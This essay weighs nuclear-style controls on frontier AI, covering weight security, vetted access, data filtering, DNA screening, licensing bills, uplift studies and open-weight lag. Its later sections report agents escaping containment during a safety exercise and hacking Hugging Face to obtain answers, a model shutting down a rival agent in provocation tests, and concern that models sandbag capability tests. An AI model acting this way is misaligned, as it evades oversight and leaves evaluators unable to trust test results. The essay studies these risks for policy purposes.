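The most serious difference between AI models and nuclear material is that models can be copied. Every bomb needs its own plutonium, so a state that controls plutonium also limits the number of bombs. Access to chips limits who can train a model, but once the weights are public, copying them requires no new training. Inspectors can also weigh a store of uranium and discover that some is missing, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place.

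Guarding the weights is therefore as important as controlling the chips. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos* (2026), judge that most frontier developers are vulnerable to attacks by highly capable states and criminals. They want the US government to develop standards for high-security data centres, including tamper-resistant hardware, and the National Security Agency to help companies detect intruders. These measures would restrict very few users, because customers can use a model without having its weights.

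Klyman and Piliero would put more effort into agreements about behaviour, because countries can restrain their use of a technology even when they can't contain it. In 2015, for example, Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. The United States also shared technology with the Soviet Union for locking nuclear weapons, and Klyman and Piliero suggest sharing AI safety technology in the same way. Such agreements might restrain governments but wouldn't bind the individuals in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

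Amodei considers aircraft and drugs the best comparison for present models, but writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", perhaps relatively soon. By this he means that they would threaten humanity and not only public safety. He gives severe biological risks as an example of what might justify stricter rules, because attackers in biology have a strong advantage over defenders. He doesn't want those rules yet, but he does want democracies to share advanced chips and chipmaking machines with one another and deny both to their adversaries.

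### Vetted access

A narrow restriction limits only a model's dangerous abilities and keeps the general model available. One way to do this is to choose who gets access. In April 2026, after Mythos Preview proved unusually good at attacking software, Anthropic gave it to the launch partners of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. SecurityBrief reported that Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

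This is close to what Bostrom recommends, since the defence comes before the threat. It keeps the model from outsiders as long as nobody steals the weights and no approved user misuses the model. But Rosen and Covino argue that limited access helps defenders only if the government and companies share what they learn and users install repairs for the flaws in time. Attackers can also study a published repair to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Organisations outside the programme could benefit from repairs to Windows or Linux, but they couldn't use Mythos to examine their own software.

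The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but argues that restriction distracts from the work of repairing software flaws. The systems for making those repairs were already struggling with the number of flaws reported, and the US administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. These problems are a good reason to pay for repairs but a weaker reason to release the model sooner, which would give attackers the same tool before the flaws were fixed.

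In June 2026 Anthropic began sorting requests as well as users. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public, which used the same underlying model as Mythos but had additional safeguards. If a request appeared to concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on Fable's answers), an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Users could still get Fable's help with a contract or a spreadsheet. With version 5.2, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

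Sorting requests this way denies honest users some of the model's ability, because a student asking about vaccines may use many of the same words as someone planning an attack. The Stimson Center also describes a worse problem, which Anthropic could easily have avoided. At first, the company didn't tell users when it had downgraded a request because it suspected distillation, so AI researchers could get the weaker model's answers without knowing it. After protests, it apologised and made the downgrades visible.

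Safeguards that sort requests can also fail. On 12 June Amazon told the White House about a way round Fable's protections. The government then barred all foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because the order was hard to follow. The models returned almost three weeks later, on 1 July, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Until then, cybersecurity teams that had been using Mythos for defence lost it too.

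### Removing hazardous training data

Vetting can't protect an open-weight model, but the developer can try not to teach it the dangerous ability. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the text it trained the model on and from the simulated tasks it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. It kept the material that taught general programming.

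Moonshot then compared the model with a similar version trained without these precautions, on a test that required finding and exploiting software flaws. The unfiltered version succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time and K3.1 Pro 81 per cent, so filtering doubled the failure rate. But the company's previous model had scored 33 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The unfiltered version improved on that score by 57.5 points, and filtering removed only about a sixth of the gain.

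The remaining ability could still do harm. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that American and British government testers had found the earlier Kimi K3 "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that extended "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This modest aim allows a model to be very good at hacking as long as a closed model is better. The company also admits that the model can still identify security flaws, according to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026).

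Filtering has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because clever wording can get round a refusal but can't retrieve something the model never learned. However, a user with the right data can retrain an open-weight model and teach it some of what the developer left out. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how difficult that retraining is. If it required a large collection of expert examples, filtering would stop most amateurs but not a state or a well-funded criminal group.

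Filtering also makes a model less useful to honest users. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old programs that get little attention. A hospital that downloads K3.1 Pro for this purpose gets a slightly worse tool and can't apply for an unfiltered version. Filtering may work better in biology than in software, because a model can learn to write programs without studying how to make viruses more dangerous, whereas programming and hacking require much of the same knowledge. But the model would then be less useful to researchers who study dangerous viruses to make vaccines.

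### Checks on synthetic DNA

A third narrow measure controls a material the attacker needs, rather than the model. Someone who has designed a virus, with or without AI, still has to make it, and buying synthetic DNA is one way to begin. Suppliers can screen orders regardless of which model the customer used, so DNA screening is closer to the control of plutonium than any check on software is.

Today's checks have gaps. US rules cover only federally funded research, some suppliers don't screen orders, and laboratories can buy machines to make DNA themselves. Bostrom proposes closing the last gap by restricting who can own such a machine and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else. Anyone wanting to make a dangerous sequence would then have to deceive one of those companies or find an unmonitored machine, and officials would have far fewer places to inspect.

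Screening an ordinary order is a minor inconvenience for most biologists. It is harder on people who work on dangerous diseases, whose legitimate orders are most likely to look suspicious, and on students or small community laboratories that have no institution to vouch for them. Bostrom's stricter version would affect many more people. A university laboratory that now makes its own DNA overnight would have to wait for a delivery, and a company would have to show its unpublished designs to an outside supplier. Closing the laboratory, or restricting a model that millions of people use for other work, would be much more disruptive.

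DNA screening can't prevent a cyberattack, because the attacker doesn't have to order any material. It also won't stop someone who already has a natural sample of a pathogen. Bostrom would add background checks and monitoring for staff in some types of laboratory, which would protect some natural samples.

### Licences and bans for whole models

Other proposals would restrict entire models. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would create an independent American agency that issued three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Data centres that could perform more than 10^17 operations per second would need another, and would have to track their hardware and check their customers. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need a third and would have to declare the application's purpose,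 though approval would be automatic if the application was much like an existing one.

The threshold for data centres is low compared with the one for training. A data centre exactly at the limit would need

10^25 / 10^17 = 10^8 seconds

or more than three years of uninterrupted work, to train a model large enough to need a licence. About 100 of the Nvidia H100 chips introduced in 2022 can reach this speed on paper. A low threshold makes it harder to divide a large training run among small data centres, but it would also require licences from many universities and companies that have no plans to train a frontier model.

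ControlAI would also prohibit four things, even in models too small to need a licence:

- systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks;
- systems whose developers can't make a robust case that they are safe and controllable;
- systems that escape their designated environment, or reach outside networks in a way the regulator considers unsafe;
- systems that improve or develop other AI systems.

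The last prohibition is meant to keep AI development under human control. If AI improves AI, a model that passed its safety tests could help produce a much more dangerous one before anyone had prepared for it. But ControlAI's wording would also cover ordinary work. Amodei says AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies, so a strict reading would ban the way they now build their models. Even a programmer who asked a chatbot to fix an error in a training program might break the rule. A narrower law could prohibit systems that carry out the whole cycle of research, training and testing without human approval at each stage. This would be less disruptive, but a company might comply by having an employee approve decisions the AI had in effect already made.

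In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill with a similar purpose, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and reviews in place, and commit the United States to seeking similar bans abroad. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", and people who tried to evade the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar liken in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

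The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many kinds of work, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Common Dreams mentions prohibitions on the ability to undermine and overthrow governments and the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

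Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that the bill would outlaw existing systems. The summary's wording supports this criticism because it doesn't say whether "human" performance means that of an average person or a leading expert, and today's best models match an average person at many tasks in law, mathematics, programming and translation. A ban on precursor traits could also cover current models. In an incident that the sponsors cited, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The sponsors see the incident as evidence that the ban is urgent, but it also suggests that companies might have to withdraw models already in use.

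The second definition is closer to the danger the sponsors describe, because it concerns the ability to take power rather than general competence. It would be much harder to test, since nobody could safely let a system try to take power. Reason also reports that Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. A regulator enforcing this ban would need to know what a company's models were doing internally. Counting chips would not be enough, because the same chips can run a model that answers customers' questions or one that designs its successor.

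## How much danger current models add, and whether tests can show it in advance

Uplift is how much a model improves a would-be attacker's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the resources they already have. Without a model, they can still use search engines, textbooks, instructional videos and free hacking programs, and may know someone with the right training. If a free video explains how to grow cells as well as a model does, the model provides almost no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

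Suppose that 2 in 1,000 people who attempted an attack would succeed with a search engine, and 3 in 1,000 if they also had a model. The model would raise each attacker's chance of success by half. If ten people tried, this would rarely make a difference, but if 10,000 tried, about ten more attacks would succeed. Many people try to break into computers, so even a small increase in their chance of success leads to more crime. Far fewer try to make biological weapons, but a single success could kill a great many people.

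Uplift also depends on whether a developer compares its new model with the internet alone or with the models already on sale. If each of eight successive models raised an attacker's chance of success by 20 per cent over the one before, every developer could truthfully report a small increase, but together the eight would have raised the chance more than fourfold. An authority that compared each model only with its predecessor might never find a reason to stop any of them.

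### Mythos Preview and software attacks

Someone attacking software usually finds a flaw, then writes an exploit, a way of using the flaw to do something forbidden, such as running a program on someone else's computer. Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had done both by itself. It exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*.

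*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found continued improvement in "capture the flag" exercises, where a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. The improvement was larger in simulated attacks that take many steps. But the simulated networks were vulnerable, and the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

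*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in June 2026, reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well models write exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Even at the low end of its interval, Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting flaws.

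Epoch AI found it much harder to tell whether the model was also better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing's members also had credits from Anthropic, so they may have found more flaws simply because they searched more. AISLE, a startup, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

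The maintainers of curl, a widely used code library, had already used several AI tools to look for flaws in it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Since curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs, this doesn't show how the model would do on a hospital's neglected software. Epoch AI thinks the practical gain was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, which saves time for the people who check the reports.

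None of these figures directly measures uplift, which is how much better the same attacker does with a model than without one. The index compares models with one another. An expert might have written many of the exploits anyway, only more slowly, and a beginner might not have known what to ask for.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, gave a better view of what AI adds in practice. Security researchers named the pair PHP2Shell. A developer working for the PHP project had noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024, in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. According to the Japanese site @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる”*, nobody then knew how to exploit it, other problems seemed more urgent, and the developers couldn't agree on a repair.

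The security company Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026. On 11 August, its researcher Ryan Austin reported a way to use the flaw to run programs on a server without a password, and OpenAI's own researchers reported the same underlying fault that day. Another security company, Wiz, reported another way to exploit the flaw on 24 August. OKDiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* reports that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol and that Wiz used both that model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

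Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* contrasts the two years in which human developers failed to resolve the problem with the two weeks that researchers with AI needed to exploit it. This comparison exaggerates how much AI helped, because PHP's developers had set the problem aside, while Calif's specialists were looking for flaws they could exploit. A person also chose where the model should look, drawing on a similar flaw from 2004. Still, Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Wiz's researchers judged the exploit to be near the limit of what people could achieve unaided. Austin told OKDiario that he had used no special models, only tools available to anyone. If so, keeping Mythos private would not have stopped an equally skilled attacker from finding the flaw first.

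The PHP project spent ten weeks preparing repairs, which it planned to release on 22 October. On 20 October, information about the flaws began to circulate online, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. The project moved the release to 21 October, but a supplier called Chainguard published repaired software several hours early, which let attackers compare the old code with the new. London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services took their websites offline as a precaution.

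How quickly a website got the repair depended mostly on who looked after its server. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked almost 88,000 sites that didn't yet show a repaired version on 22 October. On selected networks where a hosting company updates PHP for its customers, 96 per cent of the sites showed a repaired version within two days of the release. On cloud servers whose owners install their own updates, only 13 per cent did, rising to 23 per cent after two weeks. Some of these owners may have installed a repair that doesn't change the version number, though IPinfo excluded the versions it could identify as likely to hide such a repair.

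Attackers did less damage than many people had feared. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that there had been millions of attempts by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* explains that an attacker needs to know how the target's copy of PHP arranges its memory, and usually can't learn this remotely without crashing it. Three weeks after the release, only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed.

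Some of those were serious. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Dream attributed to a Chinese group. The attackers listed about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed them to 240 targets and broke into 24. On most they only left themselves a way back in, but they went further into a network affiliated with the US government. Dream found that they had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi and had installed Anthropic's coding tool, though this doesn't show how much the AI helped. *PHP2Shell Exploited in Destructive Check Point Gateway Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports another campaign, in which attackers used PHP2Shell to break into Check Point security devices and then installed a program that destroys data.

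In this case, beginners seem to have gained much less from AI than people who were already skilled. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that many of the supposed exploits in circulation were clearly generated with AI by people who lacked the expertise to make them work.

AI can also help attackers who find no new flaws. In December 2026 US officials said that hackers most likely linked to China had used an AI hacking tool called Artex to break into government systems, including networks used by the FBI and the CIA. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*, which relays a New York Times report, says Artex typically tries known flaws that the target hasn't repaired. A Chinese engineer had released it for defence, and hackers adapted it. The officials hadn't yet established how significant the breaches were. Faster repairs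 would help more against this kind of attack than licensing the most capable models, because the attacker's advantage is speed.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest public randomized trial of whether language models help novices do biology laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen out dangerous requests. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using models.

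The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher and no written procedure, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. There were five tasks:

- measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately;
- keeping human cells alive through three rounds of growth;
- assembling two rings of DNA from fragments;
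- producing a virus in cells, using a type not known to cause disease;
- measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

Together, these tasks resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the middle three tasks. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily arise by chance.

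Some of the other results favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis added after seeing the results, they estimated that models multiply the chance of success in a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Models might therefore reduce a novice's chance of success by about a quarter, or more than double it.

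The trial was too small to settle the question, because the work proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the middle three tasks. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect, although a very large uplift looks unlikely for these people and these models.

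The participants' records suggest why the models didn't help more. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not recognise such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

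Better models may make fewer of these mistakes, and people are getting more practice at using them. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, with GPT-5 available only in the last weeks, and warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would be obstacles for a real attacker. It also didn't include trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so we may learn little from it about the people best able to make a weapon.

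Anthropic has since classified its models as more dangerous in biology. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as having reached the company's threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance.

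### What a failed attempt proves

A drug trial can put a limit on the chance of a known side effect. If none of n patients suffers it, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is no higher than

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n when n is large. A trial of 3,000 patients without a single case would put the rate below about 1 in 1,000. A rarer side effect could still escape notice, but the regulator would know roughly how rare it must be.

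A capability test can show conclusively that a model has an ability, since one working exploit is enough, but failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. In one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. By the formula above, ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 per cent. An attacker who could run the model a hundred times would probably succeed at least once even if the rate were far lower.

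More attempts would narrow the range, but they can't correct for the testers' choice of methods. Ten thousand failed attempts with one method are weak evidence about a method that nobody has tried. Attackers keep looking for better tools and other ways to get more out of a model, whereas patients don't look for ways to make a drug more harmful.

The tests of Mythos Preview also had more ordinary problems. Some testers used an early version whose hacking ability was close to GPT-5.5's, but Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version. Several tests were also too easy to separate the two models, which both scored near the maximum. Epoch AI could measure the difference only because researchers had since published harder tests. A licensing authority that relied on the first results would have underestimated the model.

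Anthropic acknowledges that a score can also depend on whether a test uses open-ended or multiple-choice questions, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. It recommends testing long conversations too, because a model that handles a user's first message safely may respond unsafely by the fifth. Models now often suspect that they are being tested, and Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company is concerned a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

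### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers have to combine results like these into an overall judgement. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. The company raised its rating from "very low" to "low", partly because of how Claude Mythos 5 behaved in tests designed to provoke bad conduct. For instance, when several AI agents competed in the same workspace, Mythos 5 shut down a rival, according to @IT's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*.

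METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this judgement in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but it based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also presents METR as accepting the conclusion but questioning the method.

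METR's reason for agreeing will weaken as models improve, even if nothing else changes. A licence based on the same reasoning would need to expire early or require the developer to reapply when a new model is substantially more capable. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An authority that read only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, so examiners need access to a developer's confidential records.

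### Proof of danger and proof of safety

Tests are better at revealing an ability than at ruling one out. They can therefore supply the evidence for a rule that lets a government block a model after testers demonstrate a serious danger. But a licence that required proof that a model could never help with a serious attack would in effect be a ban, as Howard argued about open-weight models. Supporters of the comparison with aircraft could avoid this by accepting, instead of proof, the kind of structured argument that makers of submarines and railways use.

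Such a licence is more practical for software attacks than for biology. A tester can watch a model break into a simulated network, which is close to the actual harm. In biology, models were already outperforming experts on some written tests when Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices in the laboratory. An authority that relied on written tests might have blocked those models because of a benefit that the trial couldn't detect. Repeating the trial for each new model would give better evidence, but the results could come too late. The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the results appeared the following February, after developers had released newer models.

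People who would regulate only how models are used can point to the limited damage from PHP2Shell and the modest results of the biology trial. Their case depends on defenders getting the repairs first and installing them, but after two weeks most owners of cloud servers in IPinfo's data had not installed them. The evidence also doesn't show that current models provide a cheap weapon of mass destruction, which would justify controls like those on nuclear material. It does support holding back a model like Mythos Preview for a time, because the model was measurably better at writing exploits than earlier models and defenders could use the delay.

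How much a delay achieves depends on the type of harm. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' lead may have been enough for the defenders of important software (*The Next Mythos Moments*, 2026). Vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting new pathogens take far longer to prepare. If a test first revealed a serious biological danger just before a model's release, even a perfectly accurate result would come too late for most of those defences. The government would then have to keep the model restricted for much longer or accept the risk.

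## How soon a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely copied

Holding back a dangerous model helps only until people can get the same ability somewhere else. A rival developer can train a similar model from scratch, or imitate the first one by training on its answers. If the developer publishes the weights or a thief leaks them, anyone can copy them and then pay only to run the model. People who say that AI is getting cheaper may mean the cost of training, imitating, copying or running a model. These costs differ enormously, and a rule that affects one may do nothing about the others.

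### Training, imitating, copying and running

Training from scratch costs the most, at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. The eight-month halving time that Baily and colleagues found for models of a given size means the cost fell about 2.8-fold each year. The cost of reaching a given ability probably falls faster, because developers also learn to get that ability from smaller models. A rival still needs chips, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China.

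Imitation is cheaper because the imitator doesn't have to work out how to produce good answers. It sends the original model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. If each reply cost five cents, a million would cost $50,000. The imitator must also pay for the training and needs a fairly capable model to start from, but it can download an open-weight one. It can't learn an ability that the original model doesn't show in its replies, and it can't begin until it has access, so delaying a model's release also delays its imitators.

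Copying costs almost nothing. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, the file contains 8 × 10^12 bits. A connection that carries a gigabit per second can download it in

8 × 10^12 / 10^9 = 8,000 seconds

or a little over two hours. What the developer spent on training makes no difference. Stealing private weights can be expensive, because the thief has to break in first, but if the thief then puts the file online, everyone else gets it for the price of a download.

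Some open-weight models can complete the same hacking tasks as closed models for much less money. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures use the companies' advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far in long attacks.

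A November test by the security company A Security had similarly mixed results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* puts the cost per confirmed flaw at $0.81 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and between $9.54 and $31.85 with closed models. But GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, cost $10.49 per flaw, slightly more than the cheapest closed model. These figures cover only part of a full security scan.

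Someone who can't afford to rent many chips can wait for a smaller, equally capable model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. An attacker then no longer needs a data centre, so a licensing system for data centres can't catch the attacker.

### From $100 million to $1 million

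Suppose, as an illustration, that training a model with some dangerous capability costs $100 million today, and that the cost falls by the same factor r every year. After t years it will be

$100 million / r^t

It drops below $1 million once r^t exceeds 100, which takes

t = ln(100) / ln(r)

years. If the cost falls threefold a year, this takes about 4.2 years, and if it falls tenfold, two years. Few organisations would spend $100 million on a model, but a criminal group that has made money from ransom attacks might well spend $1 million.

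The effect on a fixed compute threshold depends on why the cost falls. If chips become cheaper, training the model still takes as many operations, so the threshold still covers it. But more developers can afford to cross the threshold, so the regulator has more of them to supervise. If programmers find better methods, training takes fewer operations, and the model eventually falls below the threshold.

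If the model in the example takes 10^26 FLOP to train, and better methods account for the whole threefold yearly fall in cost, training will take 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would stop covering the capability after about 2.1 years, when training would still cost $10 million. That is about two years before the cost would reach $1 million, and just as the number of possible developers would be growing. Officials could lower the threshold every year, but it would then cover more and more harmless models.

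GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, shows another way a model can get round a threshold. *GLM-5.3* (noze, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". The gains included hacking ability. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on one of Anthropic's exploit tests, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4 per cent of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 never succeeded. A regulator that counted only the compute used for the base model would have seen no difference between the two models.

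### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Once a capability appears in an open-weight model, people can get it for the cost of copying and running the file. The usual way to estimate this delay is to take an open-weight model's score on a test and find when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which measures general ability. On 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared in the 29 days since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

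Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests instead. In October, the best open-weight model on that index, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

These two estimates concern different abilities, models and dates. Lee and Barry reported their result before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. That model might not have shortened the lag much, though, because Moonshot filtered cyber-related training data. Open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability, for which Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January on another Epoch AI index. One likely reason for the larger gap in hacking is that closed models suddenly improved at it.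 AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing.

Estimates differ even for the same model and the same kind of ability. Kumari reports that the US government's testers at CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind in cybersecurity, even though they included American models that only vetted users could get. This may differ from Epoch AI's figure partly because the two organisations counted from different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* in late October that the best open-weight model matched the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests counting back from October. Counting from GLM-5.3's release in August would give about two months less.

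The measured lag also depends on the type of test. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and found GLM-5.2 four months behind. It also tested them on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 showed no lag on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. It beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fable 5 was built to pass many security requests to an older model, so its score may understate its ability.

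Developers can also prepare for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. The real lag may therefore be longer than scores on public tests suggest. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Raschka, however, puts R1 130 days behind, further than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it is hard to tell whether the gap is shrinking. In cybersecurity, AISI's measurements do show it narrowing, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

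A lag in months also implies a difference in ability. The security group Lyptus Research measures how long a hacking task a model can complete, based on the time a human would need. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models are also about 5.7 months behind closed ones. The best open models can therefore complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models can at any given time. When the closed models reached about three hours, the open ones would have been at about an hour and a half.

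### What defenders can finish in a few months

In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan don't think a delay of a few months can justify the growing burden of keeping a capability scarce. They also consider scarcity a brittle defence, because if a government relied on it and neglected other defences, a single discovery that made training much cheaper could leave the country badly exposed.

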